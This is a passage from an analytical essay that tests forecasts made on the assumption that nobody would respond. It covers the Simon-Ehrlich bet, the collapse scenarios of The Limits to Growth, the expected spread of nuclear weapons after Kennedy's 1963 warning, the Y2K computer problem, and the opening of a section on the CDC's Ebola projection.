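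The result depended heavily on the starting year, because metal prices were near a peak at the end of the 1970s. Katherine Kiel and colleagues replayed the bet over 98 ten-year periods, one ending in each year from 1910 to 2007. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight* reports that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them. This is weaker evidence than 98 independent trials would be, because the periods overlap and a century contains only about ten separate decades. Human Progress, whose authors are sympathetic to Simon, reached the opposite result by pricing metals in hours of work instead of inflation-adjusted dollars. Wages have risen faster than consumer prices, so this measure favours Simon.

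Kirchner reports in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Simon would also have won the 1980s bet on a set of 42 commodities, and would have won again in the 1990s. After 2000, industrialisation in China drove prices up sharply. Since 1900, however, the five metals' prices have changed little, even though the world economy has grown enormously, according to Marketplace. This long record is better evidence than any single decade, and it suggests that discovery, substitution and cheaper extraction have roughly kept pace with demand.

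Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, set out an argument that Ehrlich had bet on the wrong thing. On this view, prices reflect cartels, speculation and government policy, and barely reflect physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone, so he should have bet on a physical measure, such as the grade of the ore that miners dig. The point is reasonable, but neither man was betting on famine, and falling ore grades harm people mainly by making metals more expensive to produce. That cost has not risen much over the century.

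### How *The Limits to Growth* reached collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) was written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, business people and officials. It concluded, more carefully than Ehrlich, that if existing trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, most probably followed by a sudden decline in population and industry.

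*The Limits to Growth* uses a model called World3, which links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more machines for building factories. Other loops hold growth back. When food per person falls, for example, deaths rise, but investment also shifts into farming.

The "standard run" assumed no major change in the physical, economic or social relationships that had governed the world since 1900. In that run, industry grows until it has used up the richest resources. Extracting what remains takes more and more capital, leaving less for new factories, until investment no longer covers wear and tear. Industry then shrinks, farms lose the fertiliser and machinery they depend on, and the death rate rises. Population keeps growing for a while after industry starts to shrink, which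 makes the fall worse.

A larger stock of resources delays this less than one might expect. If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction g each year, it lasts ln(1 + gS)/g years. The team assumed a 250-year supply at 1970 rates. If use grows at an illustrative 4% a year, that supply lasts 60 years, and doubling it adds only 16 more. When the team doubled resources in the model, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

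*The Limits to Growth* then added other remedies to its model. Recycling that cut resource use per unit of output to a quarter still led to a pollution crisis. Also cutting pollution per unit to a quarter led to a food shortage, and then doubling farm yields brought the pollution crisis back. Population control, which Ehrlich had called "the only answer", did not prevent collapse by itself either. In another run, population stayed constant after 1975, but industry kept growing and exhausted its resources.

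The standard run already included some adaptation. Birth rates in the model fall as countries industrialise, and its equations covered the new Green Revolution grains. But these responses followed past patterns, and the team had to add any further technology by hand. Each improvement they added happened only once. If output grows 4% a year, a one-time cut in pollution per unit of output to a quarter of its original level offsets about 35 years of growth, whereas a cut of about 4% every year would hold total pollution steady indefinitely.

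Much of the dispute is about whether such steady improvement is possible. To explain why it might not be, the team gave the example of a sugar factory, where stopping all organic waste would cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it. Critics replied that scarcity raises prices, which gives people a continuing reason to find substitutes. Someone who agrees with the critics would include much of this technology in the baseline and consider the standard run an unlikely default.

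### Comparisons with later data

Researchers have repeatedly checked the model's scenarios against what happened. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) summarises the earlier studies. Graham Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that the data best fitted the standard run. *Update to limits to growth* (Gaya Herrington, 2021) compared newer data with four scenarios from a later version of the model. The closest fits were a scenario with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one with rapid technological progress, in which population levels off and serious decline comes only towards 2100.

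Nebel and colleagues made their own comparison and then had a computer adjust the model's parameters to fit about 50 years of data more closely. In their results, a lower number means a closer fit:

| Data | Standard run | Doubled resources | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
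| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Weighted total, all eight series | 0.332 | 0.347 | 0.272 |

The standard run beats the doubled-resources scenario by less than 5% overall. It does better on industry and worse on pollution, so the ranking depends on the weights the team chose for each series. Some series are also rough stand-ins. For instance, carbon dioxide in the air represents all pollution.

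The recalibrated model still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, because resources run short. Its closer fit to the past doesn't independently test the model, because the computer chose the parameters to produce that fit. The data also don't establish how large the resource stock is, although its size largely determines what causes the collapse in the model. When the search started from a doubled stock, it settled on a size between those in the two scenarios and fitted slightly better than when it started from the original figure. Nebel and colleagues also cautioned that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, and that nobody should rely on its timing of the peaks.

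A later post on the Seneca Effect blog, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, checked that timing. The recalibrated curve implied a marked slump in the world economy by 2025 at the latest, but motor vehicle production did not fall as the curve did. This is weak evidence against a collapse in the mid-2020s, since it covers only one product over two years, and it doesn't rule out a collapse later in the century.

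The earlier matches are weak evidence of collapse for the more basic reason that a world heading for collapse and one that will go on growing would both have shown rising population, output and pollution up to about 2010. The team built World3 to reproduce the years from 1900 to 1970, and its main scenarios stay close together for decades afterwards. Suppose a close fit had a 90% chance if collapse is coming and an 85% chance if it is not. Seeing the fit would then raise a 50% prior probability of collapse only to about 51%. A lasting fall in world industrial output, with resource costs climbing, would be far more informative. If that had an 80% chance of happening by 2040 if collapse is coming and a 10% chance otherwise, seeing it would raise the same 50% prior to 89%, and not seeing it by then would lower the prior to 18%.

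## Nuclear weapons spreading to 15 or more countries

Ehrlich's famine forecasts failed largely because he misjudged how farmers and families would respond. Forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons depended even more on human choices, because by the early 1960s several governments could have built a bomb if they had decided to.

### Kennedy's warning and the count since

In March 1963 a reporter asked US President John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had these weapons.

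The four were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, probably had its first by 1967, and India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974. That makes six nuclear powers in 1970 and at most seven in 1975. Pakistan and North Korea came later, and SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, counts nine today. South Africa built bombs and then dismantled them, which brings the number of countries that have ever made one to ten. Kennedy feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970.

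Whether this refutes Kennedy depends on what he meant by "successful". The test-ban talks had stalled over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory to check for underground tests. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a narrower treaty that still allowed underground testing. If Kennedy meant a full ban, he did not get one and the spread he warned of still did not happen, which counts against his claim. If he meant any serious effort to stop the spread, the claim was never tested, because countries did make such efforts. He also gave no probability beyond "may" and "possibility", which makes the warning even harder to score.

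### The estimates behind the warning

*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces the warning to a secret memorandum that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara sent Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow soon afterwards, because the cost might fall "by a factor of 2 to 5 times". Eight more would have made 12 nuclear powers, so Kennedy's figure of 15 or 20 by 1975 assumed that others would follow quickly.

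McNamara's table of 19 countries also rated how much each one wanted the bomb, but Kennedy's public warning left these ratings out. Most were low or unclear. Apart from France, only four countries had a motivation of "moderate" or higher, and one of those, Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic), was more than ten years from a first test. Adding the other three, China, Israel and West Germany, to the four existing nuclear powers gives seven by 1973, when there were actually six. The near match is partly luck, since West Germany never built a bomb and India, which was rated "low", tested one a year later.

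US intelligence agencies reached a similar view in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (June 1963). They named eight countries with the money and industry to develop nuclear weapons within a decade, but believed that only China had started. They thought Israel would probably try unless outside pressure deterred it. The other six had kept their programmes peaceful. The agencies estimated how long each would need after deciding to develop weapons, from one or two years for Canada to five or six for Italy and Japan. They judged that political determination would matter more than wealth or skill.

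Lavoy, working from a censored copy, presumed that these were the same eight countries as McNamara's. The text released since then lists Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa, so even official judgements of which countries could build a bomb were evidently rough.

### From capability to intention

Many forecasters counted the countries that could build a bomb and assumed that a large share would, without asking whether each country would decide to. The British politician Denis Healey gave the reasoning in 1960, when he wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability. Only four countries had built a bomb by then, which is a very small reference class. Healey's claim also left out Canada, which had not built a bomb even though the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox estimated in 1962 that it had been able to since 1957.

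Yusuf (2009) reviewed six decades of such forecasts in *Predicting Proliferation* and found that they were "far more pessimistic than actual developments" and that independent experts were further off than the intelligence agencies. The table compares some of the forecasts he collected with what has happened since.

| Forecast | Countries named | Those that ever built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | 3 able to within ten years | 1 (France) |
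| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 able to within five years | 3 (France, China, India) |
| McNamara, 1963 | 8 that might by 1973 | 4 (China, Israel, India, South Africa), two of them by 1973 |
| US intelligence, 1966 | 1 in a position to within several years | 1 (India) |
| Beaton, 1966 | 8 that might between 1975 and 1985 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 with the potential and incentives | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |

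The first two rows list countries that could build a bomb. Readers were wrong to treat them as predictions that all of these countries would, and it would be unfair to score them that way. Judging by capability also missed countries that did build one. The National Planning Association, an American research group, named another 14 countries that lacked only money, technical staff or some other requirement. Only four of its 26 countries ever built a bomb, and the list left out Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which also built one.

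After China's test, forecasters paid more attention to motives but still overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread. Many expected chain reactions, in which one country's bomb would push its rivals to build their own. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt sketched five such chains, one of which ran from India through Pakistan and the Middle East to Brazil and Argentina. Pakistan did follow India, but the chain went no further. Several commentators in the 1970s were certain Japan would build a bomb unless the United States renewed its promise of protection. Beaton was optimistic in 1962, but by 1966 he thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995.

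In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argued that American experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history that shaped their expectations and the policies they considered. That could explain why the errors lasted so long, but not all of them overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. Yusuf notes that in August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most probable date for it was mid-1953.

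The CIA's 1975 list is the most instructive of the failures. It included Taiwan, South Korea, Libya, Argentina, Brazil and Iran, all of which at some point took steps towards a weapon or the means of making one. The CIA had identified countries with a real interest in the bomb, but something stopped most of them from building one.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

Technical difficulty explains some of the shortfall. The CIA estimated that a minimal programme, making one or two weapons a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion, and that one making 15 to 30 a year would cost $600–700 million, not counting missiles or bombers. Such costs and a lack of engineers held back Egypt and Libya. Foreign help could enable a country to overcome these obstacles. According to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, the CIA later confirmed that China had given Pakistan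 weapons design information. But difficulty cannot explain why Canada, Sweden, West Germany and Japan did not build weapons, because they were rich and had strong nuclear industries.

Many of the countries able to build nuclear weapons had American protection. Yusuf reports that, according to a 1960 intelligence estimate, European countries would resist building bombs as long as they believed US promises to defend them, and the CIA warned in 1963 that West German interest would rise if that belief weakened. The United States could also threaten to withdraw its support. This explanation fits West Germany, Japan and Italy. It fits Britain and France less well, since both built bombs as American allies, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up the idea without belonging to any alliance.

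Others say that most governments never much wanted the weapons. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argued in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that the bomb has limited appeal and that efforts to control its spread deserve only modest credit. US intelligence had come to share part of this view by 1985, when an assessment quoted by Lavoy said that incentives in the developing world "have not been as strong as once thought". But it also found that the drawbacks of seeking a bomb had grown and the expected gains had shrunk, partly because of international controls, so it also supports the view that controls helped.

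The best-known explanation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. More than 190 countries have signed, and only North Korea has withdrawn. No country has built a bomb while under the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined.

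If the treaty or American pressure was the main reason the spread slowed, the warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted. After China's test, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which reported in 1965 that "a major effort" could halt or slow the spread. Lavoy writes that stopping proliferation became a top priority under Johnson and that the spread slowed "as a result", but the order of events alone does not show that the policy caused the slowdown. The committee also made its own default claim, that other countries were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers kept up their arms race. The race continued for another two decades and nearly all of those countries abstained, which is evidence against the claim, although "indefinitely" does not specify a date.

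### Measuring the treaty's effect

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) is the most careful statistical attempt to isolate the treaty's effect. Of thirteen earlier studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. According to the CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Fuhrmann and Lupu first used each country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty. They then matched members with similar non-members, counting each country in each year as a separate observation, and compared how often the two groups pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of pursuing them in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

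The main objection is self-selection, because countries that did not want the bomb had the least to lose by signing. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the treaty changes nobody's behaviour. Of 100 countries, 80 have little interest in the bomb and a 1% chance of starting a programme within ten years, while the other 20 are keen and have a 50% chance. If 78 of the uninterested countries and 4 of the keen ones sign, about 3% of members will start a programme, compared with about 45% of non-members, so the treaty will look extremely effective.

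Matching removes this problem only if the data reflect how much each government wanted a bomb, and governments that want one have reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged that they could not measure this perfectly, but calculated that the missing factors would have to be quite powerful to reverse their result. Their study therefore makes it more likely that the treaty restrained some countries, but the sixfold difference probably overstates its effect.

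Documents from before the treaty offer another way to learn what governments wanted. For example, *Attitudes of Selected Countries on Accession to a US-Soviet Co-sponsored Draft Agreement* (Hughes, 1965) assessed for the US State Department how countries that could build a bomb, or were interested in one, would respond to such a treaty. Judgements like these may be wrong, but signing the treaty could not have influenced them.

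### Why South Africa gave up its bombs

Lavoy dates South Africa's crash bomb programme to 1973. By 1989 the country had built six weapons that aircraft could carry. The government ended the programme that year and then dismantled the bombs.

Technical difficulty can't be the reason South Africa gave up its bombs, because it had already built them. US intelligence had underestimated South Africa in 1966, judging that it would need "substantial outside help". Treaty obligations didn't force the decision either, since South Africa joined the NPT only in 1991. But it may have been attracted by the prospect of joining, and by the trade and acceptance that would come with membership.

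Foreign pressure on nuclear programmes has a mixed record. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to use it. South Africa called off the test but went on to build its bombs, through more than a decade of sanctions.

By 1989, South Africa's government had less need for the weapons. Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops from neighbouring Angola, and the Cold War was ending. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, later told parliament that the bombs had become superfluous and an obstacle to better foreign relations. Many observers suspected that his government also wanted to keep the weapons from a future Black-majority government. Either way, the timing suggests that the government gave them up mainly because it no longer wanted them, and partly because it hoped to end the country's isolation.

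South Africa decided to end its nuclear weapons programme before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a statistical study, it appears as a non-member with a programme and then as a member without one, which makes the treaty look like the cause.

South Korea seems to have gone without a bomb for a different reason. Its government began seeking one in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. It ratified the NPT in 1975 but did not cancel the purchase until early 1976, after the United States threatened to reconsider their alliance. The government still wanted a bomb, and American pressure was probably decisive. The United States might have applied that pressure even without the NPT.

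### Recent pressure

The number of nuclear states has not grown since North Korea's first test in 2006, but the conditions that may have kept it low are weakening. SIPRI concluded in June 2026 that states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power, reversing decades of efforts to reduce their role. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. These warheads belong to the nine existing nuclear states, so the increase is not a sign that Kennedy's forecast is coming true late. The weakening of the non-proliferation regime, which The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026) lists among SIPRI's findings, is more relevant to his forecast.

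If confidence in American protection falls while the treaty stays in place, the response of US allies would help show which explanation is right. If protection has been the main restraint, some allies would start weapons programmes, perhaps in secret or after leaving the treaty. If most governments don't want the bomb, few would. South Korea is the most useful country to watch, because around 70% or more of the public there have favoured a national nuclear weapon in polls for several years. But the government may not do what the public favours, and counting South Korea as a future nuclear state because of polls and a large nuclear industry would repeat the error of the 1960s.

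## Computer failures at the year 2000

Nearly every government that considered building a nuclear weapon came under some pressure not to, so few cases show what happens without intervention. The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, seemed to provide dozens of such cases. Much of the world's software could misread dates from 1 January 2000 onwards, and experts warned of serious disruption unless organisations fixed the software in time. Some countries spent heavily on repairs and others spent little, but neither group suffered much.

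### The two-digit fault

Many programs stored only the last two digits of each year. This was a sensible economy in the 1960s, when storage was expensive, and programmers did not expect their work to last until 2000. The trouble came when a program compared a date in the 1900s with one in the 2000s. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, repeats a story that the British retailer Marks and Spencer rejected some tinned meat in the late 1980s because its computer took the tins to be nearly 90 years old. Suppose the tins arrived in 1988 and would keep until 2000:

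- With four digits, 2000 − 1988 = 12, so the meat has 12 years left.
- With two digits, 00 − 88 = −88, so the meat expired 88 years ago.

A wrong answer like this might do no harm, or it might stop a program that had no instructions for a negative number. Programmers could fix the problem by storing all four digits of the year, or by having the program read 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s. Each repair was simple, but someone had to find every date in every program. Unlike most software faults, this one could affect a great many systems at once.

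### Three forecasts

Public warnings combined three forecasts of very different severity. The mildest was that some systems, such as payroll and billing programs and hospital equipment, would stop or give wrong results if nobody repaired them.

A second forecast was that many businesses would go bankrupt because so many systems would fail at once. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or set off a worldwide recession.

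The most extreme forecast, social breakdown, depended on failures in embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines and power stations. According to The New York Review of Books, there were something like 50 billion of these chips, and it was nearly impossible to determine how many had the fault. According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, projections from late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate at 2–3%, while analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put it at 0.001%. For 50 billion chips, this lowers the predicted number of failures from at least a billion to about 500,000. The forecast of social breakdown had therefore lost its main support before 1 January 2000.

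Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, was one of the few forecasters who gave probabilities. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls telling colleagues in July 1998 that Britain had perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption and a 15% chance of lesser but significant disruption, for instance to local utilities. He gave a 60% chance of disruption caused indirectly by failures overseas and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. These forecasts took into account repairs already under way, so they were not claims about what would happen to Britain by default. But the 60% rested largely on countries that seemed to be doing little, so it could be tested against what happened there.

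### The repairs and what still failed

The Conversation repeats a common estimate of the worldwide cost, about $300 billion. Slate gives a range of $300–500 billion, of which the United States spent about $100 billion. The $500 billion figure came from a journalist at Newsweek. Some of the spending paid for new equipment that organisations would have bought a few years later anyway.

Hundreds of faults appeared on and after 1 January. The Senate committee compiled a long list from official and press sources, though it could not verify every incident or confirm that Y2K had caused it. A bank's computer fault delayed $50 million in US Medicare payments by a day. The chocolate company Godiva lost all its systems, including the cash registers in its New York shop, but had them back within three hours. A ground station for American intelligence satellites failed. In Russia's far east, a broken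 boiler pump left 8,900 people without heat. Surveys found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain and more than 15% of small businesses in France.

Lamonts Apparel, an American clothing chain, was the only bankruptcy on the list. It blamed slow sales and the unexpected cost of fixing its Y2K problems. Repairs also introduced new faults. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint part of Milwaukee's directory after a Y2K update filled it with errors.

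*Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that Y2K managers from governments and large companies compared notes in late January and found that 80% of failures were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted a service and 4% interrupted one significantly. The night of the date change was an easy test for electricity networks because many organisations had switched equipment off. By one account, power consumption was a third of its normal level, so other plants could cover for generating equipment that failed.

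The true number of faults was certainly higher. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* records that Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found some. It also quotes Bennett telling the Senate that many people abroad were "simply embarrassed". But a government cannot hide a long national blackout the way a company can hide a faulty payroll.

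### Those who did little

Before 2000, Anderson noticed that large British companies were spending hundreds of millions of pounds on the problem while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. He wrote that they "could not both be right."

Italy became the best-known example of late preparation. *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted a cabinet official as saying "I'm afraid we're starting this a little late" when the national programme began. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. In November, a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the US State Department let non-essential staff leave Russia. Many small firms and schools in richer countries had also done little or nothing to prepare.

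None of these countries had serious trouble. Italy's worst reported incident was probably at a court in Bari, whose computer erased its 1999 data. In South Korea, a court sent out summonses dated 1900 and some apartment buildings lost heat and hot water. Donella Meadows, who had used her own computer model to warn of global collapse, wrote that the idea that repairs had staved off disaster "lost all credibility on New Year's Eve", when midnight passed through Asia and Russia and the lights stayed on (Meadows, 2000).

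### The case for fixing faults as they appeared

The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had made fun of the scare in newspaper columns during 1999, later set out the sceptics' full case in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). He accepted that organisations needed to repair a few critical systems in advance, such as aircraft navigation, which has to work continuously. For most other systems he recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear.

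He argued that organisations deal with faulty software all the time, and that leap years must have produced many wrong dates that nobody thought worth reporting. He also doubted that designers would have made embedded chips depend on the date, because a device with such a chip would fail whenever someone changed its battery.

Quiggin's most interesting argument used evidence from 1999. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their software was already handling dates in 2000. Gartner, a consulting firm, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies nearly twice as many afterwards. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate was that no critical systems would fail in 2000, even without further repairs.

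The absence of serious failures in 1999 is good evidence against mass failure, but not against a handful of serious failures. If failures are independent and one was expected in 1999, there was still a 37% chance of seeing none, and nearly two more would be expected later. If ten were expected in 1999, the chance of seeing none was below 1 in 20,000. But organisations had already made many repairs by then, so 1999 doesn't clearly show what would have happened without them. Some disruption did occur that December, when a date fault in credit card machines caused delays for thousands of British retailers and customers.

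Small businesses seem to have independently done what Quiggin advised. The US President's council on Y2K explained the low number of reported failures by noting that firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. In surveys, over 70% of companies had met Y2K faults before 1 January 2000, and the public had noticed almost none of these faults. Anderson's survey of more than 150 Cambridge departments, institutes and colleges, published three weeks before that date, similarly found no faults that would have seriously affected the university's operations if staff had ignored them until January.

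### The reply: protection spread

Defenders of the repair effort answer that the countries and firms in this comparison also benefited from repairs, which their suppliers made. Software companies sent corrected versions to customers everywhere, including customers who had never thought about Y2K. Some of the equipment at Cambridge, including its magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed if the makers had not supplied patches. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused most concern in power networks, pipelines and water supply, so each manufacturer's fixes protected users in many countries.

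Multinational companies also repaired systems where governments had not. When Italy's coordinator checked with key utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Umpleby explains that foreign companies had been working with the utilities and apparently nobody had told the government. Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for extra support that kept Italian paging and radio networks running, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. But an analyst quoted in Computerworld's *Y2K glitches likely, impact limited* called the idea that Italy and Spain were suddenly ready "ridiculous".

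Late starters could work quickly because they benefited from earlier work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, reported that repairing a line of business software cost $1–2 in 1996 but a few cents once programmers had good automatic tools. Early starters had also tested power plants, telephone systems and lifts to find out which chips mattered, and they shared the results.

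Another part of the reply is that these countries relied less on date-critical computers. In Russia and Ukraine, for example, the automatic controls of coal- and gas-fired power stations had Y2K faults, but staff ran the plants by hand. This explanation is weaker for Italy, where computers were widespread. The Cooperation Center claimed that countries had spent roughly in proportion to their dependence on computers, but its spending index, which already adjusted for the number of automated systems, ran from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Cheaper late repairs may explain some of that gap, but lower dependence on computers should not explain much of it.

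The reply's most direct evidence comes from tests. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the payroll time clocks stopped working. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those would go wrong. Though these were few, the company would have had to halt any production line it could not monitor. An aluminium plant had already suffered a similar failure on the last day of 1996, when its software could not handle day 366 of a leap year and the shutdown damaged equipment. In a small example of spillover, staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control.

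Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, dismissed such test results as anecdotes that there was no reason to believe. That goes too far, since the companies are named and Anderson, who was no alarmist, found similar faults. But the tests show only that systems would have stopped, not for how long. Chrysler could presumably have opened its gates by hand. To settle the dispute, we would need to know how quickly organisations could have made repairs if thousands of them had needed the same programmers in the same week, and no test of a single plant can show that.

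### What spillover does to the comparison

An untreated case counts against a default claim only if it really went without the intervention. Suppose a country would have 100 serious computer failures if nobody anywhere repaired anything. Patches and advice from abroad prevent 90 of them, and a full national programme would prevent 5 more. A country with such a programme then has 5 failures, and a country without one has 10. Someone comparing the two would conclude that repairs prevent 5 failures, but the worldwide effort prevented 90 even in the country without a programme.

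The comparison still shows what one more country gains by running its own programme when others already have. Quiggin made this point when he asked why Australia had not copied Italy and used other countries' work. That is a fair criticism of Australian spending, but not every country could have relied on others, because somebody had to write the patches.

Quiggin also objected that patches from abroad could hardly have protected Italy if safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices. He was right about embedded chips, because someone has to go to the lift or pump to fix a faulty one. Italy had confined its efforts to critical systems, so the lack of trouble there is real evidence that most unchecked devices were harmless. It is much weaker evidence about commercial software, which suppliers could fix remotely.

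For commercial software, the best evidence of what happened without repairs comes from customers who did not install an upgrade that other users of the same product installed. The Senate committee's list includes several such cases. Some merchants who had skipped a free upgrade to their payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings. These cases show that the faults were real and that an organisation could survive them, at least while its bank, suppliers and software company were working normally.

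### The official reviews

The Senate committee concluded in February 2000 that the effort had been justified. It relied on the testimony and research that had convinced it in 1998 and early 1999, and did not estimate what a smaller effort would have achieved. It had also spent two years urging people to act, so it was in effect reviewing its own advice.

Australia's official accounting was no more thorough. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin recalled a five-page Senate report that found the country's A$12 billion had been well spent. In 2005 he had written that the only official account was a 17-page report from the government's Y2K office, which did not try to weigh costs against benefits. He also noted that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or whether another response would have been better. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor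 who had worked on the preparations, told Slate that 80–90% of the money was well spent, but this was a guess.

The opinions of people who did the work are valuable but not impartial. Umpleby reports that one manager of a large British project privately expected small effects but kept this from his superiors because he needed their support. Quiggin also had a public position to defend.

### The verdict on each forecast

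The forecast that particular systems would have faults was correct. Tests found such faults in advance, and the same kinds appeared in systems that nobody had repaired. Without the repairs, there would have been many more faults.

The forecast of widespread business failure remains largely untested for banks and other large organisations with their own software. Anderson had worked at a bank that bought an accounting package with two-digit dates in 1986 and later spent a large sum correcting it. Such a bank might not have survived a long stoppage, and many others would have been looking for programmers at the same time. The forecast was probably wrong for small firms, since most could have written invoices by hand for a few days. People who predicted mass bankruptcy also tended to assume that firms would not adapt once their computers failed, which is close to a no-response baseline.

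The forecast that embedded chips would cause social breakdown was wrong, and by late 1999 the tests had given good reason to reject it. Some critical systems did need repair. Reactor monitoring systems in Russia and Ukraine had the fault, and shutting the reactors down in winter would have left people short of electricity, so American and European engineers helped repair the monitoring systems. This example justifies finding and fixing a few critical systems, which even Quiggin supported, but it does not support the belief that billions of ordinary devices were about to fail.

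## Epidemics in which nobody changes behaviour: Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

Organisations repaired most Y2K faults before they could do harm, whereas people respond to an epidemic while the harm is growing, and usually respond more as it grows. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) left this response out of a famous projection for Ebola in West Africa in 2014, as did Imperial College London in one for COVID-19 in Britain and the United States in 2020. Both teams said they were assuming no change in behaviour, but many people took the results for predictions.

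### How a fixed reproduction number produces exponential growth

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. After n rounds of infection at a constant R, the number of new cases per round has multiplied by Rⁿ, which is exponential growth if R is above 1. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases, R stays at 1.5 and each round takes 12 days, the tenth round, 120 days later, brings about 5,800 new cases. If people instead become more careful after the fifth round and R drops to 0.9, case counts are the same for the first 60 days, but the tenth round brings only about 450 new cases.

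R depends on the germ, how many people a patient meets, how closely, and how many of them are immune. Its value at the start, when nobody is immune and nobody has reacted, is called R₀. On a no-response baseline, growth slows only when there are fewer people left to infect.

### CDC's projection for Ebola

By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 3,685 Ebola cases in West Africa. In September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues used a spreadsheet model to project future cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They sorted patients into three groups: those in hospitals or Ebola treatment units, those at home or in the community with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. In the model, each patient in the first two groups infected fewer than one other person on average.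 The team adjusted the risks of transmission until the model matched the case counts up to late August, then ran it forward.

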